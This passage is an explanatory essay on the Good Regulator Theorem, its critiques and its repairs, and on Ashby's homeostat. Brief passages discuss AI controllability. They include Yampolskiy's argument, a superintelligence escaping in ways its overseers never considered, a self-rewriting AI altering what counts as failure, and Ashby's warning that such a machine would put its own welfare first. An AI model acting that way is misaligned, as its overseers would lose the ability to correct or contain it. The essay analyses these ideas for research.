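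An optimal regulator may still choose at random among several responses in the same state, but by the lemma they all lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore always use any one of them in that state without changing the entropy of Z. Fixing one response for each state turns the list of probabilities into a function h from states to responses. Conant and Ashby called the result the simplest optimal regulator, and their theorem is that its responses are related to the system's states by such a function.

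### The living room in numbers

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. Some of the ways of running the heater give these results:

| Mild evening | Frosty night | Frosty night, window open | Resulting temperatures | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | High | Always 20 °C | 0 bits |
| Off | Coin toss between low and high | High | 20 °C (5/6), 24 °C (1/6) | 0.65 bits |
| Off | Low | Low | 20 °C (2/3), 16 °C (1/3) | 0.92 bits |
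| Low | Low | Low | 24, 20 or 16 °C (1/3 each) | 1.58 bits |
| Any setting at random | Any setting at random | Any setting at random | Anything from 12 to 28 °C | 2.20 bits |

The second row illustrates the lemma. A third of all nights are frosty, and the coin comes up "high" on half of those, so the room reaches 24 °C one night in six. The entropy is 5/6 × log₂(6/5) + 1/6 × log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits. Because 20 °C is already the more common temperature, the family should replace the coin with the setting that produces it, which is "low". The entropy then falls to zero.

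The fourth row shows how little we can learn about a regulator from the theorem's conclusion. A heater left on low has one response to each kind of weather, so it satisfies the conclusion just as the perfect thermostat does, although it regulates the room worse than the coin-tosser. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign one of three settings to each of three kinds of weather. Only one keeps the temperature constant, but all 27 are models of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

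### Not every good regulator

Now suppose a faulty valve makes "low" and "high" both give 20 °C on a frosty night with the window shut. The coin-tosser then keeps the room at 20 °C in all weather. The temperature's entropy is zero, so no regulator can do better. But the coin-tosser still responds at random on a frosty night, so it is not a model by the paper's own definition.

In their first comment after the proof, Conant and Ashby wrote that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate, but that these are all "unnecessarily complex". The word "every" in their title is wrong without that qualification. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that the remaining regulators are the simplest. A device that never behaves randomly may take more work to design than one with a little noise in it.

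The restriction to optimal regulators matters more in practice. If the coin in the living room were weighted to come up "high" on only one frosty night in a hundred, the entropy would be about 0.03 bits. The family would hardly notice the difference from a perfect thermostat, but the theorem wouldn't apply because the regulator wouldn't be optimal. Brains are surely not optimal regulators either, yet Conant and Ashby ended their paper by claiming, "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

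### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby considered carefully what the word "model" means. They started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, about a hundredth of the size in every dimension, which anyone would accept as a model. A model of Switzerland may have exaggerated mountains, and a map of an underground railway may keep only the connections between stations. They found they could keep loosening the relation between a model and its original without reaching any natural boundary between models and other things.

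They then looked to mathematics, where an isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure in both directions, but they found about as many definitions of isomorphism as of a model. They admitted that an author could make almost any claim, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". The definition they settled on was the function h. If σ(i) is the state that an input i produces in the system and ρ(i) is the response it produces in the regulator, the regulator is a model when

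ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every i.

Although the state determines the response, someone who knows the response may learn nothing about the state. In a house with walls so thick that the weather makes no difference indoors, a heater on low might always give 20 °C, so the thermostat could leave it on low all year. The thermostat's response would still be a function of the weather, because a function can give the same output for every input, but nobody could learn from the heater whether it was freezing outside.

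Thobani gives a similar example from golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter, and the golfer always holds the putter at 63 degrees. The regulation is perfect and the angle is a function of the hole's location, but Thobani sees no interesting sense in which the angle models that location. Conant and Ashby widened this gap between the theorem and the ordinary meaning of "model" by calling the relation they had proved "isomorphic" in their abstract. A thermostat that never changes its setting is not isomorphic to the weather in the usual sense.

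A second gap is that the regulator in the proof receives the state of the world directly, whereas a capable system usually has to work it out from partial evidence. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that responds to some input, then prove their result for one that sees the state, without mentioning the change. A regulator that merely copied the state as its output would count as a model, however complicated the system was.

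Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. On his reading, the paper proves that the best noiseless regulator is equivalent in behavior to one that first reconstructs the state and then uses it to choose a response, though it need not reconstruct anything internally. Similarly, two calculators can give the same answer to every sum even if one calculates the answers and the other looks them up in a list. Wentworth later proved stronger versions, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the work.

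### How people have used the theorem

Readers who know only the title can easily think the theorem proves that intelligence requires an inner picture of the world. Thobani gives several examples. In 2013, the psychologist Martin Seligman and his colleagues cited it as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations that let people imagine possible futures. A 2020 guide for new graduate students in robotics cited it, along with a related result from control engineering, as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model.

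*Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a blog note on reinforcement learning, reports that people usually treat the theorem as a strong argument for model-based methods in AI. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A model-based system learns to predict what its actions will lead to, whereas a model-free one learns only which actions tend to be rewarded in each situation. The theorem can't favour model-based systems, because a model-free system that has learned the best action for every situation, and always takes it, also meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model. They required only that a regulator assign one response to each state. The note treats the theorem as describing a single-step decision, so the regulator has no future to predict. Its author had not read the 1970 paper and relied on a later tutorial.

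People who study complex systems still regard the paper highly. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, part of a collection of the foundational papers in complexity science, reinterprets it using modern information theory.

### The charge of triviality

The mathematician John Baez tried to read the paper in 2016 and got stuck. According to a passage quoted by a reader of Wentworth's post, Baez found basic notation used in nonstandard ways and no clear statement of what the theorem assumed or concluded, so he published his own guess at its core. He too thought the paper fell short of its title. The same reader found that someone had asked for a rigorous proof on a question-and-answer site and received no reply, although the paper had more than 1,300 citations by then. The reader suspected that people had seen the confident title and many citations and assumed others had checked the proof.

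A forum essay from August 2022 calls the main theorem correct but trivial. It says the more interesting claim, that a regulator must have a model of the system to act optimally, is false. The essay argues that regulation is just ordinary decision-making. In each state, some responses are best, and choosing one of them for each state gives a function from states to responses, which is obvious without a theorem. The essay also observes that if the outcome doesn't depend on the state, the regulator can ignore the state.

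*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes a similar complaint about this family of results. Its author, a student at Conant and Ashby's old university, asked a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering about the related result from control engineering. Neither recognised it, and when the student explained it, the teacher called it trivial and said that was probably why nobody knew it. Two people are a very small sample, as the student more or less admits, but a comment evidently by Wentworth fully endorses the student's view of the original theorem.

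The charge is fair if it concerns the conclusion, but the argument in the 2022 essay makes the problem look easier than it is. When the family has already chosen 20 °C, the thermostat can find the setting that gives 20 °C separately for each kind of weather. When the aim is only to lower entropy, Wentworth notes, a decision in one case can affect the best choice in another. Whether 20 °C is the right temperature on a frosty night depends on what happens on mild evenings, because the thermostat needs a temperature it can reach in all three kinds of weather. Conant and Ashby's lemma therefore needs the concavity of entropy, and is a small but real piece of mathematics.

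### Low entropy and good outcomes

Entropy is a limited aim for a regulator because it measures only how spread out the outcomes are, not whether they are wanted. In the house with thick walls, a heater that never comes on might keep the room at exactly 16 °C all year. That would be perfect regulation by the paper's definition, even though the family would be cold.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean the streets will sometimes fail, so their state will vary, while one that does nothing leaves them always full of garbage and so counts as good. If cleaning left the streets clean on 80% of days, the entropy would be about 0.72 bits, compared with zero for doing nothing.

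Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby used "good" to mean good at keeping the output regular, and had said so openly. That is true, and it matches the distinction in Ashby's textbook between the regulator and the controller who sets its target. Thobani relays a suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought holding the outcome steady was the hard part and where to hold it was a matter of choice. This defence works for the living room if the heater can hold any temperature equally steadily, but it fails for the streets. Clean streets are harder to maintain than dirty ones, so a regulator that minimises entropy will choose the easier target, whatever the controller prefers.

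Wentworth offered a different defence. Z can be defined to include coin tosses, with more tosses for worse results, so that lowering the entropy of Z amounts to improving the result. Another commenter worked out that this definition needs an adjustment. Wentworth conceded that the 1970 proof does not cover the altered problem, presumably because the state and the response no longer determine Z.

### What can be said for Conant and Ashby

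Conant and Ashby defined their terms and stated the main qualification. Their theorem about the simplest optimal regulators is valid if one accepts their definition of a model.

The theorem also has a practical use, which Conant and Ashby mention in their second comment. A designer who allows random responses has infinitely many regulators to consider, because the probabilities can take any values. The theorem shows that the best of them is always among the functions from states to responses. For the living room, that leaves 27 candidates, few enough to check by hand.

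The word "model" also fits better in the cases that interested Ashby most. His law of requisite variety assumes that no response gives the same outcome in two different states. Under this assumption, a regulator that achieves the same outcome in every state must use a different response in each one, so an observer could work out the state from the response alone. For example, a neighbour who knew that the perfect thermostat had set the living-room heater to high could tell that there was a frost and that someone had left the window open.

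Even a one-to-one correspondence may not be enough to make something a model in the ordinary sense. Thobani describes a bicycle suspension spring whose length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the front wheel. The spring helps regulate the ride, but few people would say it has a model of the terrain. Thobani proposes that a model has to make predictions that represent features of the target system, and that the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor can regulate the living room's temperature perfectly without predicting anything, because it only has to look up the right setting for the weather it detects.

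## How did alignment researchers repair the good regulator theorem?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in 2021 by requiring more of the regulator. In his strongest version, the regulator gathers evidence and stores a summary before it receives its task. Under strict conditions, the best summary amounts to a probability for every possible state of the system. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model than the function in Conant and Ashby's proof. Later results apply to more kinds of regulator but tell us less about their internal structure.

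### Looking for a world model

In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth uses the bacterium *E. coli* to explain what he wanted from such a theorem. If someone drops a sugar cube into its water, the bacterium tracks the sugar concentration as it swims. It keeps going while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. In this way, bacteria from all over a tray soon gather around the cube.

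Biologists say that a bacterium collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions, but their equations describe only chemicals that affect one another. No one has a general method for finding a goal or a model in those equations. Neural networks present the same difficulty, because they contain too many numbers for a person to understand by reading them. Wentworth wants a way to recover the model from the low-level workings of any system that seems to model the world.

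A theorem could give researchers reason to expect a model inside a capable AI system, and it could also describe the model's mathematical form so that they would recognise it. Wentworth calls such results selection theorems. They describe the properties that systems acquire when a process such as evolution or neural network training selects them for success.

### Evidence instead of the state

In the 1970 proof, the regulator sees the state of the system directly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth first has the regulator see evidence X instead of the state S. Suppose the living-room thermostat has a camera pointed at the street, and every picture shows clearly what the weather is. Thousands of different pictures can show a frosty night. If the best thermostat has no needless variation, it responds to all of them in the same way, as though it had worked out the weather and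 discarded the picture.

Evidence usually leaves some doubt, so Wentworth's next version allows for that. He also replaces low entropy with expected utility, the average score of the outcomes. After seeing evidence x, the regulator chooses the response r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and u(r, s) is the score of the outcome that r produces in state s. The probabilities P(s|x) together form the posterior distribution, which says how likely each state is given the evidence.

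The evidence affects this calculation only through the posterior distribution. If the radio and the newspaper each leave a 40% chance of frost, the same thermostat settings are optimal after either, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the posterior distribution.

Like the original theorem, this result is only about behaviour, so a thermostat could look up each forecast in a list without representing a probability anywhere.

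### Storing evidence for an unknown task

In Wentworth's strongest version, the regulator receives its evidence before it receives its task. Suppose a computer that looks after a house receives one of four weather reports each morning. In the evening it receives its task, which is to protect either the garden plants or the water pipes from frost. By then it no longer has the report, only the note it stored that morning.

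Covering the plants costs £1, and a frost would do £4 of damage to uncovered ones, so it is worth covering them if the chance of frost is above 1/4. Draining the pipes costs £3, and a frost would do £5 of damage to full ones, so it is worth draining them if the chance is above 3/5. These invented figures give the following best actions:

| Morning report | Chance of frost | If the job is plants | If the job is pipes |
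|---|---|---|---|
| Mild southerly wind | 10% | Leave | Leave |
| Newspaper forecast | 40% | Cover | Leave |
| Radio forecast | 40% | Cover | Leave |
| Clear, still air from the north | 80% | Cover | Drain |

If protecting the plants were the only job, the computer could store just "cover" or "leave", and the note wouldn't distinguish a 40% chance of frost from an 80% chance. With two possible jobs, the note has to determine the right action for either one. The computer can still forget whether it received the newspaper or the radio forecast, because both lead to the same best actions. It has to keep the other reports distinct, so it needs three different notes, one for each probability in the table. If the four reports are equally likely, the notes have an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the report itself.

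Wentworth's proof generalises this. Let M(x) be the summary the regulator stores after evidence x. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior distribution, they have the same best response in every task, and a regulator that stores as little as possible will give them the same summary. If they give different distributions, Wentworth assumes that in at least one possible task the best responses differ. The summary must then keep them apart, in case that task comes up. So

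M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The summary must hold the full distribution because of the assumption about tasks. Suppose a fifth report gave a 30% chance of frost. The computer could store the same note as for 40%, because neither of its jobs calls for a different action. A third job, in which acting was worthwhile only above 35%, would require different notes for the two. If the job could have any threshold, the computer would have to store the exact probability. With more kinds of weather, it would have to store a probability for each, provided the jobs depended on all of them.

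### How much the proof assumes

Wentworth lists four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions. Its information must arrive in at least two stages, so that it has to keep some of the first until the second. Storing information must carry a large enough penalty that the regulator keeps no more than it needs. Finally, the later information must determine which task the regulator faces, and the range of possible tasks must be wide enough to separate any two posterior distributions. For convenience, he also assumes a single optimal strategy.

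The storage condition is easy to overlook. A computer with plenty of memory could keep the whole morning report and make equally good decisions in the evening. Its memory would contain enough information to work out the chance of frost, as the newspaper does, but storing that information doesn't require calculating the chance. Large neural networks have room to store a great deal that they don't strictly need, so the condition may not hold for them.

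The repaired theorem, like the 1970 original, applies only to a regulator that is exactly optimal. Suppose the pipes job came up on only one evening in a thousand, and the computer saved memory by storing the same note for 40% and 80% and never draining the pipes. After the fourth report, it would face an expected £4 of damage instead of paying £3 for draining. The average loss is about a fortieth of a penny an evening, but even that puts the computer outside the theorem. A training process might well leave such a loss uncorrected.

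Readers of the post quickly applied it to neural networks. The training data would be the early evidence, the network's learned parameters would be the stored summary, and each new input would be the task that arrives later. One reader concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks would build and use internal models of their environments, and urged Wentworth to publish a paper. Wentworth thought the outline was basically correct, but warned that working out which part played which role would take careful work for each kind of network. He had no plans to do that work himself, because he had become more interested in when a model not only gives the right answers but also copies the structure of its environment.

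Another reader raised a problem for anyone hoping to find and inspect such a model. The house computer could label its notes 1, 2 and 3 in any order, so an inspector who found a 2 in its memory would have to watch what the computer did with it to learn what it stood for. If the 2 led the computer to cover plants and leave pipes alone, the inspector could infer only that the chance of frost was between 25% and 60%. The reader concluded that the whole regulator, not the stored summary alone, encodes the posterior distribution.

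### Harwood's explanation

The original theorem remained hard to learn. Alfred Harwood found no explanation of it in control theory textbooks, and the best he could find elsewhere was a 44-page primer whose first 15 pages covered mappings and conditional probability. He wrote his own, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), during a fellowship in agent foundations. It proves the result with little more than the concavity of entropy. Harwood concludes that it is a neat theorem about random variables that shows little about models. He writes that someone being very generous might call a fixed response to each state necessary, but not sufficient, for a regulator to model its environment.

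Harwood wrongly says that changing how likely each state is would not change the optimal regulator. That holds in his example, where the regulator can reach the same outcome in every state, but not in general. Suppose the living-room heater loses its high setting. On a frosty night with the window shut, it can bring the room to either 20 °C or 16 °C. It can also reach 20 °C on a mild evening, and 16 °C on a night with the window open. To keep entropy low, it should heat the room to 20 °C on the frosty night if mild evenings are more common than nights with the window open, and to 16 °C if they are less common.

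This link between different kinds of night made Wentworth unsure whether his result for partial evidence would hold for entropy, since in his proof the regulator makes the best choice for each piece of evidence separately.

### Entropy with partial evidence

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, evidently also by Harwood, settles the question Wentworth left open. It covers a regulator that sees only evidence, and it allows chance to affect the outcome even when the state and the response are fixed.

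Suppose that after evidence x the regulator uses response r₁ with probability q and r₂ the rest of the time. Let A be the distribution of outcomes over all occasions if it always used r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always used r₂, with everything else unchanged. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and because entropy is concave,

H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

So at least one of the fixed responses does as well as the mixture, and strictly better if A and B differ. The argument accounts for the links between cases that had worried Wentworth, because A and B include what happens after all the other evidence. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between responses that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and the simplest optimal regulator doesn't randomise at all.

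A similar argument shows that the response depends only on the posterior distribution. If the newspaper and the radio imply the same chance of frost, then knowing which one the thermostat received gives no further information about the weather. A thermostat that responded differently to them would in effect be choosing its response at random.

The author stresses that this result, too, is only about behaviour. Researchers in agent foundations want to know whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, and neither this theorem nor the original can settle that. Of the versions so far, only Wentworth's version with a stored summary constrains the regulator's internal structure.

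### The dispute about thermostats

A commenter on the post couldn't think of a practical system the theorem described. Besides the familiar complaint that low entropy needn't mean good outcomes, the commenter objected that the set-up leaves out time. The regulator gets no information about the outcome, so it is "working in the dark", and the outcome never affects the system. The commenter pointed out that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets without modelling or learning anything, and said that all of control theory fell outside the theorem.

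The author replied that old cybernetics papers used "regulator" loosely. The process could be imagined as starting afresh at every moment, and a regulator that knew how its response would turn out didn't need to observe the result. But the author accepted that the theorem was a toy model, probably useless for most control engineering, and couldn't offer an example that would meet every objection. The author thought the theorem was interesting for agent foundations, because reaching a goal often requires reducing entropy. If the target was 25 °C, a thermostat that left a room equally likely to be at any temperature from −25 to 75 °C would get the average right, but a better one would keep the temperature within a narrower range. The commenter answered that a worse thermostat could keep it within an equally narrow range around 40 °C.

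The commenter is right about ordinary thermostats, which respond to the difference between the actual and set temperatures. Wentworth remarked that Conant and Ashby's theorem becomes trivial when applied to feedback. But the commenter exaggerates in saying "all of control theory", because a thermostat with an outdoor sensor fits the theorem well. The objection still matters for AI because a system working on a long task keeps observing and responding to the results of its own actions.

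### Beliefs that an observer attributes

A theorem from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, does cover the ordinary thermostat. Researchers in the field had built many simple machines that performed tasks with no apparent model of anything, which seemed to contradict Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator has a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) responded to this apparent contradiction by keeping the claim but changing what it means to have a model.

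Suppose the family wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 °C, and the thermostat checks the temperature once a minute. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C, turns it off at 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The heater and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Each is acceptable to the family, and each leads to another on the list. "On at 21" is not on the list, because the room would reach 22 °C a minute later.

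Virgo and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if at least one list like this exists, so that a system that starts on the list stays acceptable for ever. An observer can then use the list to attribute beliefs to the agent. If K is the list, the agent's belief when its internal state is x is

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ K},

the set of environment states that appear on the list alongside x. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. When the heater is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

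These beliefs change much as a sensible person's would. With the heater on, someone who thought the room was 19 or 20 °C would expect it to be 20 or 21 °C a minute later. If the sensor then detects 21 °C, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its belief becomes "20 or 21". A person would know the room was exactly 21 °C, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details as long as its new belief still includes every state that the evidence leaves possible. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goals are being met.

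The agent doesn't have to be optimal or as simple as possible. It can act over time on feedback, and it may see only part of its environment. But the proof assumes that nothing happens at random and that time moves in steps. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to systems with randomness.

The theorem is so general that the model it attributes to a system may contain very little. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, but the theorem still attributes to it a model of its surroundings, which Virgo and colleagues call trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. Because a model can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always begin by building one.

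They also insist that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the agent. An observer who chose a different goal or list might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. This makes the theorem a poor tool for inspecting an AI system. The observer must know how the room warms and cools to write the thermostat's list. The beliefs come from the observer's own knowledge of the environment, so they couldn't reveal what an AI system had learned about something its overseers didn't understand.

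### Agents that adapt to change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reach a more informative conclusion by requiring that the agent be able to adapt to changes in its environment. They prove that such an agent must have learned a causal model of the environment, which describes how some things depend on others. The agent's behaviour is enough to identify the exact model if it always acts optimally, or an approximate one if it only keeps its losses within a limit.

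Conant and Ashby considered a single environment, where a heater left on low counts as a model of the weather. If people instead kept altering the house, replacing the windows one month and moving the heater the next, a heating system could hardly adjust well every time without some information about how windows and heaters affect the temperature. An observer could learn about those effects by recording all the system's adjustments. The result also allows for imperfect agents, unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem or Wentworth's.

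Richens and colleagues continued this work in 2025. Virgo and colleagues describe the 2025 work as extracting world models from agents trained on several tasks, and suggest that their own theorem could provide groundwork for it. The 2025 work clearly resembles Wentworth's result, in which the regulator needs a full model only because it might face any of many tasks. A system that does one task in one setting can often work with a fixed response.

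However, an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour without finding it inside the agent. For example, the observer might learn from the heating system's adjustments that it accounts for the windows, without knowing which component does so.

### "People can't model superintelligent systems"

Yampolskiy includes the theorem among the impossibility results in his case that people can't control AI. In a forum summary of his paper, Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen quote the claim that every good regulator must be a model of its system, then say that "people can't model superintelligent systems". They leave the reader to conclude that people can't regulate such systems either.

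The conclusion would follow if "model" meant the same thing in both steps. Under the 1970 proof's definition, a person is a model of an AI system if they respond in a fixed way to each of its states. Someone who presses the stop button in every state meets that definition. In the second step, modelling a superintelligence presumably means understanding it or predicting what it will do. People may well be unable to do that, but Conant and Ashby didn't prove that a good regulator has to.

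The theorem describes the best possible regulator but doesn't establish how good that regulator is. This limits its use to Yampolskiy, though he might reply that it suits his purpose because he demands complete safety. Even if every possible way of overseeing a superintelligence ended in disaster, one of them would still have the lowest entropy, and it might be one that led to the same disaster every time.

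Wentworth's version would serve the argument better. Overseers do gather evidence before they know which decisions they will face, and they can't remember everything. If they met all of his conditions, they would have to carry a posterior distribution over the states that mattered to those decisions. But that distribution can be vague. An overseer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan is dangerous can refuse to approve it without understanding it. Similarly, a zookeeper who can't predict what a chimpanzee will do next may still know that it can't open the gate. A superintelligence might find a way out that its overseers had never considered, and then their probabilities would be badly wrong. That is a good reason to worry about the quality of the overseers' evidence, which none of these theorems addresses.

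Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", and says he is aiming for the first. The claim that people can't model a superintelligence is of the second kind unless someone defines "model" and proves the claim.

A commenter on the summary agreed that superintelligence poses severe control problems but denied that the arguments proved anything impossible. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of Yampolskiy's paper and undersold his survey of results from other fields. Judging his whole case by this one argument would be unfair.

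### Must a decision-maker have a good model?

Chin and colleagues use the theorem to support practical advice about the deciding step in their control cycle. They cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that the decision-maker must have a good model of the environment, because it can't reasonably determine what its interventions will do without one. The model must capture every feature needed for control, which may include how things change over time and how people relate to one another.

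The 1970 proof supports very little of this. It deals with a single decision, so it can't show that a regulator must represent time. It also doesn't require a regulator to work out the effects of its actions. Chin and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a mapping from what the system senses to what it does. If the system senses the state of its environment, any fixed mapping of this kind already counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, so their theorem gives no reason to say the model must be good.

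The advice is still sensible for the organisations they mainly have in mind. A company considering expanding into another country may collect data for years before it decides, and may not see the results for years afterwards. It can't wait for each error and correct it, as a thermostat does, so it should have some idea of what will happen.

Wentworth's theorem also fits their account better than the one they cite. They expect anyone in control to revise goals when circumstances change. A company that might change its goals next year doesn't yet know which of this year's information it will need, just as it isn't settled in the morning whether the house computer will have to protect the plants or the pipes. The company therefore has a reason to keep a general picture of its market as well as the figures for its current plan. A thermostat has only one goal, so it doesn't need a general picture.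 No real company makes optimal decisions or stores as little information as possible, so Wentworth's proof doesn't strictly apply, but his reasoning explains why an organisation with changing goals would want a model.

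## What is ultrastability, and has alignment research used it?

An ultrastable system can cope with new conditions without a model, by repeatedly changing its own settings until it finds some that keep it stable. In 1948 Ashby warned that a powerful machine of this kind would put its own welfare before that of its users. At least one alignment writer has since proposed giving AI systems goals like those of the homeostat, Ashby's ultrastable machine, apparently without drawing on his work.

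### Two feedback loops

One of Ashby's favourite examples was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, or crouch and stalk them. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby wanted to know what changes in the kitten's brain, and why the changes are usually for the better.

No single part of a brain is right or wrong by itself. An engine driver who sees a red signal may have to bend his elbow to close the throttle. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, bending his elbow opens it. Nothing in the life of a nerve cell corresponds to a train or a signal, so the cell can't contain a rule for choosing the right movement.

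Ashby's solution needs two feedback loops. In the first, which runs all the time, the kitten moves, the heat on its skin changes, and its nervous system responds with another movement. The second loop changes how the nervous system responds, but it acts only when an essential variable, such as skin temperature, passes a limit. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) matches the first loop to frequent small disturbances and the second to occasional lasting changes. For the living-room thermostat, a frost is a small disturbance, and an electrician who reverses the wires causes a lasting change.

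When a bad setting drives the essential variable back to its limit, the second loop changes the setting again. A good setting keeps the variable within its limits, so it stays in place. The loop doesn't compare settings or work out which would be best. Ashby likened this process to natural selection, in which dead organisms can't breed. If one setting in five works and each change is a random draw, the search takes five tries on average.

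This arrangement saves the designer much work. Ashby estimated that to stabilize an ordinary system of a thousand variables, a designer may have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. For an ultrastable system of the same size, the designer has to specify only about six things.

### An episode in the homeostat

The homeostat consisted of four boxes, each with a magnet on top that could swing from side to side. As a magnet swung, it moved a wire through a trough of water, and the wire's position determined how much current the box sent to the other three. Those currents pushed the other magnets, which changed the currents that came back. With suitable settings, all four magnets settled in the centre and returned there if someone pushed one aside; otherwise, they swung outwards faster and faster.

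The second loop worked through a rotary switch in each box. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the switch began stepping through its 25 positions, each of which changed the strength or direction of the incoming currents. The switch stopped when the magnet came back. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers, so he hadn't arranged for the right one to come up. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

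Ashby recorded one test in which he used only two of the boxes. He set the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2 by hand and left the effect of magnet 2 on magnet 1 to a switch. At first the pair was stable. When the operator pushed magnet 2 aside, magnet 1 moved in the same direction, and then both returned to the centre.

The operator then reversed the connection from magnet 1 to magnet 2. Both magnets moved away from the centre and passed their limits, and the switch moved to a new position. By luck, the first new position worked, and the magnets came back. When the operator pushed magnet 2 again, magnet 1 moved in the opposite direction to before, because the switch had reversed the connection from magnet 2 to magnet 1.

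Algebra explains why this worked. Suppose magnet 1 affects magnet 2 with strength a, and magnet 2 affects magnet 1 with strength b. When either magnet moves, the effect returns to it through both connections, so the returning push depends on the product ab. Reversing one connection changes the product to −ab, and a push that had opposed the movement now adds to it. Reversing the other connection as well restores the original product, because (−a)(−b) = ab. When the operator reversed the hand-set connection a second time, the switch had to move three times before it reached a position that worked.

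Ashby described other tests in a 1948 article for *Electronic Engineering*, reprinted in the Australian magazine *Radio Science* (1949). His colleagues tried to disrupt the homeostat by turning a magnet round, putting bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing only one way, and tying two magnets together with a glass fibre. Each time, the machine found settings that worked.

The test with the fibre also shows a weakness. In the recording in Ashby's book, the machine became unstable again when the operator removed the fibre. Its new settings depended on the fibre, a peculiarity of the test. The homeostat also had no room to store old solutions, so it lost each one when it found the next. Ashby compared it to a child who could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two. He thought more units and some minor alterations would fix this.

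Time's *The Thinking Machine* described the homeostat as "comfortable" when its magnets were centred and "uncomfortable" otherwise, and reported that Ashby said it really thought. Ashby was more careful in his 1948 article, where he asked whether the homeostat was a brain and answered that it was "as yet too larval".

### What stays fixed when a machine changes itself

Some alignment researchers worry about AI systems that could rewrite their own programs. Ashby considered a simpler form of this problem before he described the homeostat. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he set out to show that a machine can obey fixed laws and still change its own organisation. Yet Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), a commentary on one of his later papers, states that one of his goals was to reject the idea that a machine or an organism can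 change its organisation by itself.

The two positions can be reconciled because, as Ashby explained in *Design for a Brain*, the answer depends on which variables the observer counts. An observer who can see only the magnets will find that the homeostat sometimes changes its behaviour for no visible reason. An observer who can also see the switches will find one unchanging set of rules, which determines when each switch moves.

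The homeostat could therefore change its connections but not the rule that a magnet at 45° sets off a switch. If it had been able to change that rule too, it could have moved the limit to 90° and stopped searching while its magnets were still far from the centre. Similarly, people need to know whether an AI system that can rewrite its own program can alter the part that determines what counts as failure. Ultrastability doesn't prevent such a change, so the designer has to put that part out of the system's reach.

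### Who sets the essential variables?

Evolution produced an animal's essential variables, whereas Ashby chose the homeostat's. Di Paolo finds the idea of an essential variable less clear than it seems. He asks how a truly essential variable can leave its limits without killing the animal and, if the animal survives, in what sense the variable was essential.

In Ashby's recordings, the homeostat sometimes failed several times before it found a setting that held, although Complexity Digest's account says that it "expired" if a random change failed. It could keep trying because a magnet at 45° did no damage. Ultrastability is useful to an animal only if the limit that starts the search comes well before the limit that kills. Pain, for example, makes a kitten move before the fire has injured it badly. The designer of a machine has to decide how early the warning should come, and some dangers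 may give no early warning.

An essential variable can also stand in for what the designer wants. In an experiment published in 2000, Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce simple robots that moved towards light. He also selected them for keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a moderate range. When a neuron became too active or too quiet, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped each robot's left and right sensors, which had never happened during their evolution. The robots became unstable, their connections changed, and eventually they approached the light again.

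The second loop responded only to the neurons' activity, not to light. The robots presumably recovered because evolution had linked moderate activity to approaching the light. If a robot's neurons had stayed moderately active in the dark, the second loop would have left it there.

### The warning of 1948

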